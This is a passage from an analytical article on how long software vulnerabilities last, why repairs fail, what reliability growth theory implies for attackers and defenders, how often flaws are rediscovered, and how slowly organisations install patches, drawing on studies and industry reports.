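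Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that the oldest parts of such a program may be maturing, so that few vulnerabilities remain in them. Another possibility is that few are found there because nobody looks. They doubt that bug hunters treat old code very differently from even older code, but they did not measure where people searched.

### Why other studies give shorter lifetimes

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. In half of the projects, the median vulnerability lifetime exceeded 438 days. Across all projects, a third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years. The oldest, in the Kerberos 5 login software, had lasted over 21 years.

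These figures are deliberate minimums. Li and Paxson traced only the lines that a repair changed or deleted, and took the most recent date they found. They had to ignore the 22.8% of commits that only added lines, so they could not have dated the printer flaw. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this approach on vulnerabilities with known origins, it underestimated their lifetimes by an average of 347 days.

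The choice of starting point can affect the measured lifetime even more. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found that half survived for at least 511 days, with a mean of 948. They counted from the last commit that contributed to each vulnerability, because they considered it incomplete until then. About 61% of the vulnerabilities had more than one contributing commit, with an average of 1,520 days between the first and last. Counting from the first commit would therefore raise the mean to about 1,875 days (948 + 0.61 × 1,520).

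That would be longer than the 1,501 days reported by Alexopoulos and colleagues, but it is probably an overestimate. When Iannone and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 68% of the commits identified as contributing to a vulnerability had done so, and a wrongly included commit can make the gap between the first and last contributing commits look too long.

Programmers can change a file many times without noticing a vulnerability in it. The median vulnerability survived nine changes to the files involved. One in the web server CivetWeb survived 1,692 changes to a file of more than 19,000 lines, and the fix altered only two comparisons.

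Dangerous flaws don't seem to be found any sooner than minor ones. Li and Paxson found almost no relationship between a vulnerability's severity score and its lifetime (rank correlation −0.062). Lifetimes did differ greatly by type of flaw. The median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a website's input, and 781 days for buffer overflows.

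However, these types of flaw occur in different kinds of software. When Alexopoulos and colleagues compared them within Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately, the differences in lifetime were not statistically significant. They conclude that memory errors are no harder to find than other flaws in the same program, and only seem harder because they are common in programs where flaws of every type last longer.

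### Repairs that fail

Some vulnerabilities survive their first repair because it is incomplete, and some repairs break something else. To estimate how often either happens, Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities with more than one repairing commit. They excluded those whose commits all fell within 24 hours, since a developer may have split one repair across several commits. That left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total, and they inspected 50 of these by hand.

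In 26 of the 50 cases the first repair was incomplete, and in 17 it introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. If these shares hold for the full 14.2%, about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced a new error. Because the sample was small, the true figure for incomplete fixes could be from about 5% to 9% by this method. Li and Paxson could find a follow-up commit only if its message mentioned the CVE number or the earlier commit, so they probably missed some failures.

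The typical incomplete fix took another six months to correct, and the typical harmful fix took a month. During those six months, an owner who had installed the incomplete patch might reasonably have believed the machine was safe.

Ordinary bug fixes can also create vulnerabilities. Iannone and colleagues classified commits by keywords in their messages and found that 37% of those that contributed to a vulnerability were apparently meant to fix a bug. A team that rushes out more repairs may therefore add new flaws unless it tests each repair well.

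### Repaired in public, announced much later

Some vulnerabilities are missing from public catalogues long after someone has reported or fixed them. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim et al., 2026) defines a vulnerability as "protracted" if at least a year passed between its first trace on GitHub and its publication in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government database built on CVE entries. Of the 20,951 vulnerabilities that could be traced, 3,228 (15.4%) were protracted. This delay excludes the time before anyone noticed the flaw, so it doesn't measure how long the flaw was in the code.

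They studied 94 of these cases closely. The median time from report to repair was 9 days, but the median time to public disclosure was 619. In 65 cases, at least part of the delay came between the repair and the NVD entry. One project repaired a flaw in September 2015 without announcing it, and its NVD entry appeared in July 2019. Maintainers misjudged the importance of the report in 27 cases, and in 16 the project was no longer active. Ten cases had incomplete fixes. For example, the developers of the file-transfer program ftp-srv responded to a report within two days, but the flaw was still exploitable and they didn't commit a second repair for another 17 months.

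Sridharkumar and colleagues then tested whether existing detection software could have flagged such cases earlier. They ran five detectors (four, according to the abstract) on code, commits and discussions from before the NVD entry. Together, the detectors flagged 1,059 of 2,402 protracted vulnerabilities, or 44%. Only 1,213 of the vulnerabilities had material that any of the detectors could process, and they flagged 87% of those.

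The detectors also flagged many harmless cases. LineVul, which examines source code, flagged 473 of 476 harmless cases but only 219 of 486 vulnerable ones. DeepDFA and PatchRNN also flagged a larger share of the harmless cases than of the vulnerable ones. A developer could learn little from such warnings, so the 44% figure overstates how useful the tools are.

Sridharkumar and colleagues examined 111 missed cases and found that in 71 of them, the project's records contained words closely matching the standard description of that type of weakness. A person reading the discussions might have caught more of these cases. Attackers can read the discussions too, perhaps years before a machine's owner hears of the problem.

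### The original code of OpenBSD

Repository studies mostly compare flaws at the time of repair. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) instead tracked 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years to see whether it became more secure with age. OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers emphasise secure coding.

Ozment and Schechter called code "foundational" if it predated the first version they studied and had not changed since. By the end of the study, 61% of the lines were foundational. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been present from the start. The old code therefore accounted for about as many of the reported vulnerabilities as its size would suggest.

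But people had all seven and a half years to find flaws in the original code and less time to find them in later additions. If developers added code at a steady pace, the newer lines were available for about half as long on average, and would have had nearly twice as many reported vulnerabilities per line per year as the original ones. The comparison is rough because developers also removed or rewrote some of the original code.

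Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which people reported foundational vulnerabilities had fallen, but the improvement was slow. According to Li and Paxson's summary of the study, it took about 2.6 years to remedy half of the known vulnerabilities in a release. The foundational vulnerabilities had existed for some time before the study began, so their full lifetimes were longer.

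The code that developers added or changed for each version had between 0 and 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines. Ozment and Schechter expected these densities to rise as people reported more vulnerabilities.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, but the researchers found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. If so, the improvement came from repairing old code, and a project that keeps adding new code has to keep making repairs to sustain it. Not every data set contains such an improvement. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods.

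### Flaws that nobody has found

Researchers can date a flaw only after someone has found it, so measured average lifetimes leave out undiscovered vulnerabilities, which may include the oldest ones in a program. When people find many old flaws at once, the average jumps.

Suppose developers normally repair 100 vulnerabilities a year, with an average age of three years. One year, they also repair 50 that are 15 years old, which a new tool has found. The average age at repair that year is (100 × 3 + 50 × 15) / 150, or seven years. The measured lifetime has more than doubled, although the program now has 50 fewer old flaws. AI tools that search old code could have the same effect, so a rise in measured lifetimes after they are introduced would not prove that programmers had become more careless.

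A growing program has the opposite effect and makes the average too low, because recent flaws outnumber old ones. If vulnerabilities last six years on average but programmers introduce 10% more of them every year, the average age at repair will settle at about 3.8 years. The start of the records also limits how old a flaw can appear. The kernel's git history begins in 2005, so older code is dated to that year. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded flaws that old from their set of known origins because they would have looked too young.

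CVE records also often omit flaws that developers catch quickly. Syzkaller, a program that tests the kernel with huge numbers of unusual requests, had found more than 3,000 bugs that developers then fixed, but most never received a CVE number. Developers fixed some before the next release, and it was unclear whether others affected security. A study based on CVE entries therefore misses many of the shortest-lived flaws.

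Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for the effect of fuzzing, a kind of automated testing that came into wide use for open-source software around 2016. They expected vulnerability lifetimes in the kernel to rise at first, as fuzzers found old flaws, and then to fall as continuous testing caught new mistakes early. Memory errors, the main target of fuzzers, should have followed this pattern more closely than other flaws. By 2020, when their data end, lifetimes for memory errors and for other flaws still followed similar trends, and neither had fallen as expected.

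One reason may be that the first stage lasts much longer than expected. The researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of flaws in the kernel's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, after resuming testing. Two of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known origins were USB driver flaws that syzkaller had found, and each had been in the kernel for more than 13 years. Later researchers used a different fuzzer to find still more USB flaws in kernel versions that others had already tested extensively.

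## Whether finding flaws makes software run out of them

Every repaired flaw leaves one fewer for attackers to find, so a long enough search should eventually make a program safe. Reliability growth theory, which predicts how often a program will fail as testers find and remove its flaws, suggests that this takes extremely long for large programs. They can become far more reliable and still contain many flaws.

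### From one flaw to many

Suppose testers choose inputs at random and a flaw makes a program fail once per 1,000 hours of testing on average. The chance that no tester has come across the flaw after t hours is e^(−t/1,000), which is 37% after 1,000 hours, 5% after 3,000 and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. For a flaw that causes E failures per hour, the chance is e^(−Et).

A large program's failure rate falls much more slowly than it would if all flaws were equally easy to find. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explained why the failure rate after t hours of testing is roughly K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the program. To make failures ten times rarer, testers have to test for ten times as long.

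Some flaws are much easier to find than others. A flaw that causes failures at rate E has a chance e^(−Et) of remaining after t hours of testing, so it adds E × e^(−Et) to the program's expected failure rate. Obvious flaws add little because testers have probably removed them already, and obscure flaws add little because they rarely cause failures. An individual flaw adds most if its rate is about 1/t, so rarer and rarer flaws become the main cause of failures as testing goes on.

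In the distribution that Brady and colleagues derive, the number of flaws with a rate near E is proportional to 1/E. As many flaws then appear once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours as once in 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up all their contributions gives

∫ (K/E) × E × e^(−Et) dE = K/t.

Suppose a program has 500 flaws. A hundred of them each cause a failure once in 100 hours on average, another hundred once in 1,000 hours, and so on up to once in a million hours.

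| Hours of testing | Flaws left | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 426 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 326 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 226 | 4.7 |

After 10,000 hours of testing, the program fails less than 1/200 as often as it did at first, but it still has 45% of its flaws. Testing from hour 1,000 to hour 10,000 removes 100 flaws, and removing the next 100 would take another 90,000 hours. If all 500 flaws had been equally easy to find and the program had started with the same failure rate, 10,000 hours would almost certainly have been enough to find every one.

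The K/t rule holds once testers have run more tests than the program had flaws, provided they have tried only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Real programs usually meet both conditions. A small program with only a few flaws can still improve exponentially.

### IBM's rare faults

The evidence for K/t comes mainly from E. N. Adams's 1984 review of the fault history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Adams found much the same spread of failure rates in many products. Brady and colleagues read his tables as showing that the number of faults with a failure rate near E is proportional to E^(−1.5) for the more common faults and to 1/E for the rarer ones. On that reading, each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten, the number of faults near that rate roughly triples among the more common faults and stays the same among the rarer ones, when counted over tenfold ranges of failure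 rate.

Most faults would thus hardly ever affect a typical customer. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a small number of frequent faults early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, he thought a typical customer should usually repair a fault only after it caused trouble, partly because repairs can introduce new faults.

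That advice assumes that faults appear by accident. An attacker who knows of a flaw can trigger it at will and can use it to break in, even if a customer would encounter it only once in a thousand years. Security therefore depends more on the number of flaws left than on the failure rate, and testing reduces that number far more slowly than it reduces the failure rate.

### One attacker against a large testing team

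In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson uses the theory to argue that attack is easier than defence. He supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he should find 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours of testing a year.

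Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the first year and so has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Finding that many would take 100 million hours. In the example's 10 million hours, Brian would find only about 10,000 bugs and have a 1% chance of finding Paddy's. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing Paddy's bug.

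Anderson considered three possibilities that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy needs just 100 helpers, or other attackers willing to trade what they know. One change may remove many bugs at once, for example if half of them are of a type that a new compiler can prevent. Developers could also make the security-critical part small enough to search completely. Anderson thought this unlikely in practice, because it would make applications harder to write for the platform, and platform owners compete for developers.

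### When both sides search more

Cheaper testing would help Paddy and Brian alike. Let N be the number of bugs, r the rate at which an hour of testing finds any particular one, and a and d the total hours that the attacker and the defender have spent. If the two search side by side, the expected number of bugs that the attacker finds first is

N × a/(a + d) × (1 − e^(−r(a + d))).

The fraction is the attacker's chance of finding a bug before the defender does, and the bracket is the chance that anybody has found it. The attacker can also find N × (1 − e^(−ra)) × e^(−rd) bugs that the defender still doesn't know about. The table applies both formulas to Anderson's example, with 10 million hours for Brian, and then multiplies both sides' hours by the same factor.

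| Hours multiplied by | Found first by Paddy | Still unknown to Brian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 63 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, both sides have searched so little of the program that they rarely find the same bug. The number Paddy finds depends on his own hours, and doubling Brian's would make little difference to it. By the last row, the two have found nearly every bug. Paddy found about 100 of them first, which is his share of the combined effort (one part in 10,001) multiplied by a million bugs. From then on, only relative effort determines how many he finds first. In the rows between, cheaper testing first worsens Brian's position and then improves it.

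Absolute effort still affects how long Paddy can use each bug. At 10 million hours a year, Brian needs 100 years on average to find a particular bug. At 10 billion hours a year, he needs about five weeks.

These results depend on Anderson's assumption that every bug is equally hard to find. If the rates are spread out as in the K/t theory, both sides come across the easy bugs early and the overlap is larger. The expected number of bugs that only the attacker knows is then

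K × ln(1 + a/d),

which depends only on the ratio of the two sides' hours. Suppose that Windows had 100,000 bugs in each tenfold range of rates, so that K is about 43,000. Paddy, with one ten-thousandth of Brian's hours, would have about four bugs to himself. Multiplying both sides' hours by ten would leave him with four, though they would be different and more obscure ones. If Brian alone doubled his hours, Paddy would have two.

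The defender's extra work therefore helps here, but a determined attacker still has bugs to exploit. This holds only until the two sides have found even the bugs with the lowest discovery rates. The supply then runs out, as in the last row of the table.

Anderson made a similar argument about open and closed source code in 2002. If publishing the code makes every flaw ten times easier to find, attackers benefit, but so do the people testing it. After the same number of hours, the defenders have removed enough extra flaws to offset the attackers' gain, so the attackers' success rate stays at K/t. If only the defenders could read the source, that rate would fall to K/(10t). If a company tests its product without outside help and later leaks the source, the attackers gain the advantage instead.

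### Sparse or dense

The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Dan Geer have framed the question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces the number left and may well remove a flaw that an attacker has or would soon find. If they are dense, the attacker uses another one.

Rescorla argued in 2004 that, in the dense case, publishing flaws can do more harm than good. When a researcher discloses a flaw and the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they exploit it on machines that nobody has patched yet. If the researcher keeps quiet, attacks happen only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently. In that case the victims suffer a period of secret attacks, followed by the same public attacks as before. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

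p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage,

where p is the chance of rediscovery. If the secret attacks would cost $2 million and the public ones $10 million, p has to exceed 83%.

Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in existing software. He assumed that people find vulnerabilities in random order, so vulnerabilities are almost never rediscovered in a program that has an almost unlimited supply of them. He found no reliable sign that discoveries were slowing down in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. His most favourable estimate was that people would find half of the vulnerabilities in about 2.5 years.

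Even if attackers would eventually rediscover every flaw, Rescorla saw some value in delay, because most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. With this estimate and a discount rate of 3% a year, early disclosure is worthwhile only if secret attacks would increase the total damage by at least 12%.

Thor Lancelot Simon challenged the assumption of random order straight away, on a cryptography mailing list in June 2004. He said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that how often people independently rediscover bugs was an open question that needed more study.

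*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities, and Ozment could confirm that two or three people had independently found 14 of them (7.7%). The true share was probably higher, because a second report could count only if it arrived before the patch, usually within a few months, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

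Ozment also fitted reliability growth models to 39 vulnerabilities in an early version of OpenBSD. Two fitted acceptably, with one estimating that only about 4 vulnerabilities remained and the other about 11. He later withdrew this analysis in favour of his larger OpenBSD study with Schechter, which found a slower decline. A model can fit past discoveries well and still give a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain.

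### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 reached quite different rediscovery rates. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, draws on a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that the rate was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

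Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in four open-source products and found an overall duplicate rate of 12.7%. In the Chrome browser, 195 of 1,798 vulnerabilities (10.8%) had at least one duplicate. The rate was 14% for Firefox and 21.9% (77 of 352) for Android. In the encryption library OpenSSL, 2 of 57 vulnerabilities had duplicates.

The gap is even wider over short periods. In Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, so at least 6.5% of the flaws had been rediscovered by then. That is more than seven times RAND's three-month rate.

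Much of the difference comes from which flaws the researchers counted. The RAND data contain flaws that skilled specialists had turned into working exploits and kept secret. People who collect exploits have good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that had been reported to vendors, often in products that many people search and whose vendors pay for reports.

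The two studies also observed rediscovery differently. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only once the flaw became public, so they would have missed an attacker who found it and said nothing. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry most about rediscovery by such attackers. Herr and colleagues could see second reports to the vendor before any announcement, but they stopped counting when the flaw became public, so their rate misses anyone who would have found it later.

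Duplicates are also hard to count. The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper gave rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher than the revised version. Some of the supposed rediscoveries in Chrome came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same flaw twice, or from one person sending two reports. The revised version excludes these but still counts a flaw as rediscovered if both Google's system and an outsider found it, even if they used the same type of tool.

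The RAND exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, but a quarter became public within a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average in his experience was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. He may have been selling exploits for more closely examined software, and a seller also benefits when customers need frequent replacements.

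Neither study settles whether vulnerabilities are sparse, because the rediscovery rate can be high even when a program has a very large number of flaws. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in a program, and 10 are the same. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the program would have about 100 × 100 / 10 = 1,000 flaws. But suppose it has 100 easy flaws and 10,000 hard ones, and each team finds 30 easy ones and 70 hard ones. On average, they would share about 9 easy flaws and 0.5 hard ones, so the overlap would be almost the same even though the program has about ten times as many flaws.

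Some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while the large remainder hardly shrinks as flaws are fixed. This mixture also fits Adams's data, and Rescorla thought it more realistic than a rediscovery rate of zero. Fixing the obvious flaws takes opportunities away from ordinary attackers, but few from a well-funded group that looks for obscure ones.

### Search that is not random

Reliability theory treats each hour of testing as a random sample of what the program can do, but people search where they expect to find something. Ozment suggests that they find the same flaws because they use similar tools, look at the same small security-critical parts, or hear about a new type of mistake and check popular products for it. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in the graphics libraries of various operating systems. Heartbleed had been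 in OpenSSL for about two years when researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other, as Herr and colleagues recount.

Testers who spend all their time on a tenth of a program rid that tenth of bugs as thoroughly as if they had spread ten times as many tests over the whole, but the bugs in the other nine-tenths remain. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in software that the first team considers finished. They recommend that different testers work in parallel because each will then find bugs more often.

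AI search changes this assumption the most. A flaw that random inputs trigger once in a million hours may be easy to spot for a system that can read the code and reason about it. As such flaws move from the hard group to the easy one, many old ones may be found quickly. A drop in reports after a surge like that of 2026 could then mean only that people have found what the current tools can find. A better model, or a new way of prompting the same one, might start another surge.

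Attackers and defenders who use the same AI model will probably find more flaws in common than two human teams would, which favours whoever searches first. A vendor that scans its code before release could remove most of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would find, but it would have far less protection against an attacker with a better model.

### Flaws that depend on each other

The theory also assumes that finding one flaw doesn't help a searcher find others. But a programmer who forgets a check in one place may have forgotten it elsewhere, and anyone can learn what to look for from a published repair. An AI agent can search a whole program for variants of a mistake at little cost. Defenders can use such searches to remove a group of flaws together, as in Anderson's compiler example, while attackers can use them on products whose developers have repaired only the original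 case.

Flaws can also be harmful in combination. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency may have the skill to combine several minor flaws into a working exploit, so a count of individually dangerous flaws can understate what such an attacker can use. An agent that can test combinations automatically would give less skilled attackers some of the same ability. But repairing a single flaw breaks every combination that depends on it.

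### Repairs and new code

The simplest version of the theory assumes that every repair removes one flaw and adds none. Adams's version allows for imperfect repairs by assuming that each removes only 0.85 flaws on average, and one of the models that Ozment fitted to OpenBSD likewise estimated 0.15 new flaws per repair. At that rate, reducing the total by 100 flaws takes about 118 repairs. The number of flaws still falls, and the failure rate still follows K/t with a different constant. AI-written repairs would change this conclusion only if they added about as many flaws as they removed, although faster repair leaves less time to notice the bad ones.

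New code adds more to a program's failure rate than code that has been tested for longer. A program might have two equally large parts, each with a K of 10. If developers have tested the old part for 100,000 hours and the new part for 1,000, the old part causes 0.0001 failures an hour and the new part causes 0.01, which is 99% of the total. This is why Brady and colleagues expect only limited gains from building programs out of well-tested components.

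If developers keep adding code, the failure rate cannot fall towards zero. Brady and colleagues apply the same mathematics to living species, where mutations keep introducing defects, and get a rate of K/t plus a constant. Software under continuous development should have a similar minimum failure rate, which AI coding tools can raise even while AI search reduces the number of older flaws.

A product that receives only repairs could, in principle, run out of the flaws that affordable tools can find. But few products still in use go long without other changes, and those that do have often lost the developers who would repair them.

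### Repairs that nobody has installed

In reliability theory, a flaw disappears as soon as a tester finds it. In Anderson's story, Brian sends Microsoft so many reports that the company starts ignoring them, and the bugs he found stay in Windows. AI search can produce reports faster, but it does not give a vendor more people to check them or an owner more time to install patches.

The speed of installation also affects Rescorla's calculation, because most of the damage from disclosure comes from attacks on machines that have not yet been patched. If faster installation cut the public damage in the earlier example from $10 million to $1 million, and the secret damage stayed at $2 million, disclosure would reduce the expected damage whenever the chance of rediscovery exceeded 33%, rather than 83%.

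## How quickly patches reach machines, and what delays them

Organisations install most patches for dangerous flaws within a few weeks but leave some machines unpatched for a year or more. Published median patching times range from 9 days to almost six months, largely because researchers count different machines and measure from different starting dates.

### Scans and company records

Researchers can track patching from outside or inside a network. From outside, they send a request to every public internet address and judge from the reply whether the machine still has a particular flaw. Repeating the scan shows how fast the number of vulnerable machines falls. An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, instead used 30 months of data already collected by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. He counted how many systems each day appeared vulnerable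 to any flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue.

A scan covers machines whose owners would never answer a survey, but it misses those behind a firewall, such as most office computers. It can also make a patched machine look unpatched, because many machines reveal only a version number and some suppliers add a security fix to an old version without changing that number. If a machine disappears between two scans, its owner may have patched it or switched it off.

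The inside method uses companies' own records. A vulnerability scanner lists the software on each machine and compares it with known flaws. Each match is recorded as an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine, which stays open until the scanner no longer finds the flaw. Firms that sell these scanners pool the records of thousands of customers. The pool includes internal machines, but only those that paying customers know about, so a branch-office printer missing from a company's inventory would probably be missing from the pool too.

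Measurements of patching time can start when the flaw becomes public, when the patch comes out, when CISA lists the flaw or when the company's scanner first detects it. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) describes a study that measured from disclosure to the patch's arrival on users' machines, so the total includes both the vendor's delay in releasing the patch and the owner's delay in installing it.

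### Reading a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of machines still unpatched after a given number of days. For the 300 label printers, it starts at 100% on 15 June, when the manufacturer releases the update. It falls to 99.3% when the company patches its two trial machines, to 0.3% on 18 July and to zero on 9 November, day 147. The median is the day the curve crosses 50%, which here is day 33.

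Some machines leave the records before anyone patches them. Imagine 100 machines, of which the owner patches 40 in the first week. The owner then scraps 20 of the others and patches 10 of the remaining 40 in the second week. Counting the scrapped machines as patched would put the unpatched share at 30%, and counting them as unpatched would put it at 50%. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the shares that stayed unpatched among the machines still under observation each week:

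(1 − 40/100) × (1 − 10/40) = 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%.

A median time to patch calculated only from completed repairs leaves out every machine that is still unpatched. If a company patches half its machines within a week and never patches the rest, that median is less than a week, even though half the machines are still vulnerable.

### Heartbleed and 8.4 million computers

Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was unusually easy to measure from outside because a scanner could send a harmless malformed request that only vulnerable servers answered. For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric and colleagues (2014) began scanning two days after OpenSSL disclosed and fixed the flaw on 7 April.

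"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimates that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. By the first scan, 11% were still vulnerable, but none of the hundred most popular sites was. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable nearly two months after disclosure.

Some operators seem not to have known that their machines were vulnerable. In an experiment with about 150,000 vulnerable machines, researchers warned some operators first and used the others for comparison. The warned operators patched at a rate nearly 50% higher. Many of them still did nothing, so ignorance was only part of the reason machines stayed unpatched.

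Heartbleed could expose a server's secret key, and an attacker who had copied the key could keep using it even after the patch, so sites also needed to replace their keys and certificates (the files that prove a site's identity). Only about a tenth of the sites found vulnerable in the first scan replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key.

Internet scans provide little information about programs on personal computers. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used records that Symantec's security software had collected from 8.4 million computers over five years. It tracked the patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs, including browsers, media players and document readers. When an exploit for one of these vulnerabilities came out, typically at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch.

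Patches reached users sooner when programs updated themselves, and security analysts patched their own computers faster than other people did. This suggests that users' habits and the method of delivery cause much of the delay, since everyone had access to the same patches. But the computers studied mostly belonged to people who had installed security software, so the figures may overstate how quickly computers in general are patched.

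### A tenth of the backlog each month

Companies have many flaws to fix at once. In 2019 a typical organisation closed about one in ten of its open vulnerabilities each month, whatever its size, according to *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, and Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking vulnerabilities. A 2022 measurement put the figure at about 15%.

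If an organisation closes a constant share of its backlog each month, the backlog settles at the number of new vulnerability instances per month divided by that share. An organisation that gets 1,000 new instances a month and closes 10% of its backlog will end up with 10,000 open ones. At 15%, it would have about 6,700. If the number of new instances doubles and the share stays the same, the backlog doubles.

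Most of that backlog may never matter. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* describes a 2022 analysis from the same series that covered 9.6 million machines and 637.5 million vulnerability instances, or about 66 per machine. Flaws from the KEV catalogue made up only about 1% of the open instances, although nearly every organisation had some. A company could therefore have a large backlog and still promptly fix the flaws that attackers are known to use.

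### Known exploited flaws in 2025

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that organisations fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations also had more to patch. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026), the median number of KEVs per organisation rose from 11 to 16. The data come from more than 13,000 organisations, CyberScoop reports, and run from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Verizon's full *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

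If only 26% of KEV flaws were fully remediated by the end of the period, the 43-day median must describe only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. Half of those, about 13% of all KEV flaws or one in eight, were fixed within 43 days. A company that expects to fix half its KEV flaws in that time would be far too optimistic.

"Fully remediated" most likely means that an organisation has removed a flaw from every machine on which its scanner found it, though Verizon's summary doesn't define the term. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026), a security vendor's account of the report, says that the share left unremediated rose from 12% to 16%. That leaves 58% partly remediated, and a single machine can hardly be partly patched. By this standard, the logistics company would not have fully remediated its flaw on 31 October, with 299 of its 300 printers patched.

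This also explains why 26% is consistent with much higher figures from some of the same data. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) analyses the records that Qualys, a scanner vendor, supplied to Verizon, in which customers had closed 91.1% of KEV instances by the end of the latest year. If each machine independently had a 91.1% chance of being patched, a flaw on 14 machines would be patched on all of them in about 27% of cases (0.911¹⁴). Missing patches tend to cluster on neglected machines, so a typical flaw is probably on more than 14 machines.

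The comparison with the previous year is less certain. According to SecurityWeek, the 32-day median in Verizon's 2025 report is for flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as the gateways staff use to connect from home. About 54% of those flaws were fully remediated. *Decoding the Digital Battlefield*, a personal blog by ogwilliam, puts that year's median for the whole KEV catalogue at 38 days. If this is right, the like-for-like rise is 5 days instead of 11. However, the blogger may have confused the median with the 38% of flaws that were fully remediated, and Verizon itself treats the 32-day and 43-day figures as comparable.

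### Fast at first, then hardly at all

Qualys tracked 1.01 billion instances over four years, each running from November to October. The table gives the percentage still open at various times after CISA added the flaw to its catalogue.

| Days since listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 68.1 |
| 28 | 44.6 | 34.8 | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| 91 | 32.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 20.6 |
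| 182 | 25.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| 364 | 18.0 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

The longer a patch has been missing from a machine, the less likely anyone is to install it soon. In the latest year, owners closed about 20% of the remaining unpatched instances per week between day 7 and day 28, about 6% per week from day 28 to day 91, and 1.5% per week in the second half of the year. In source code, by contrast, an old flaw is about as likely to be repaired in the coming year as a new one.

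The 9% left after a year amounts to about 47 million instances. The true share may be slightly higher, because CISA listed some of the flaws late in the period and Qualys could not follow them for a full year.

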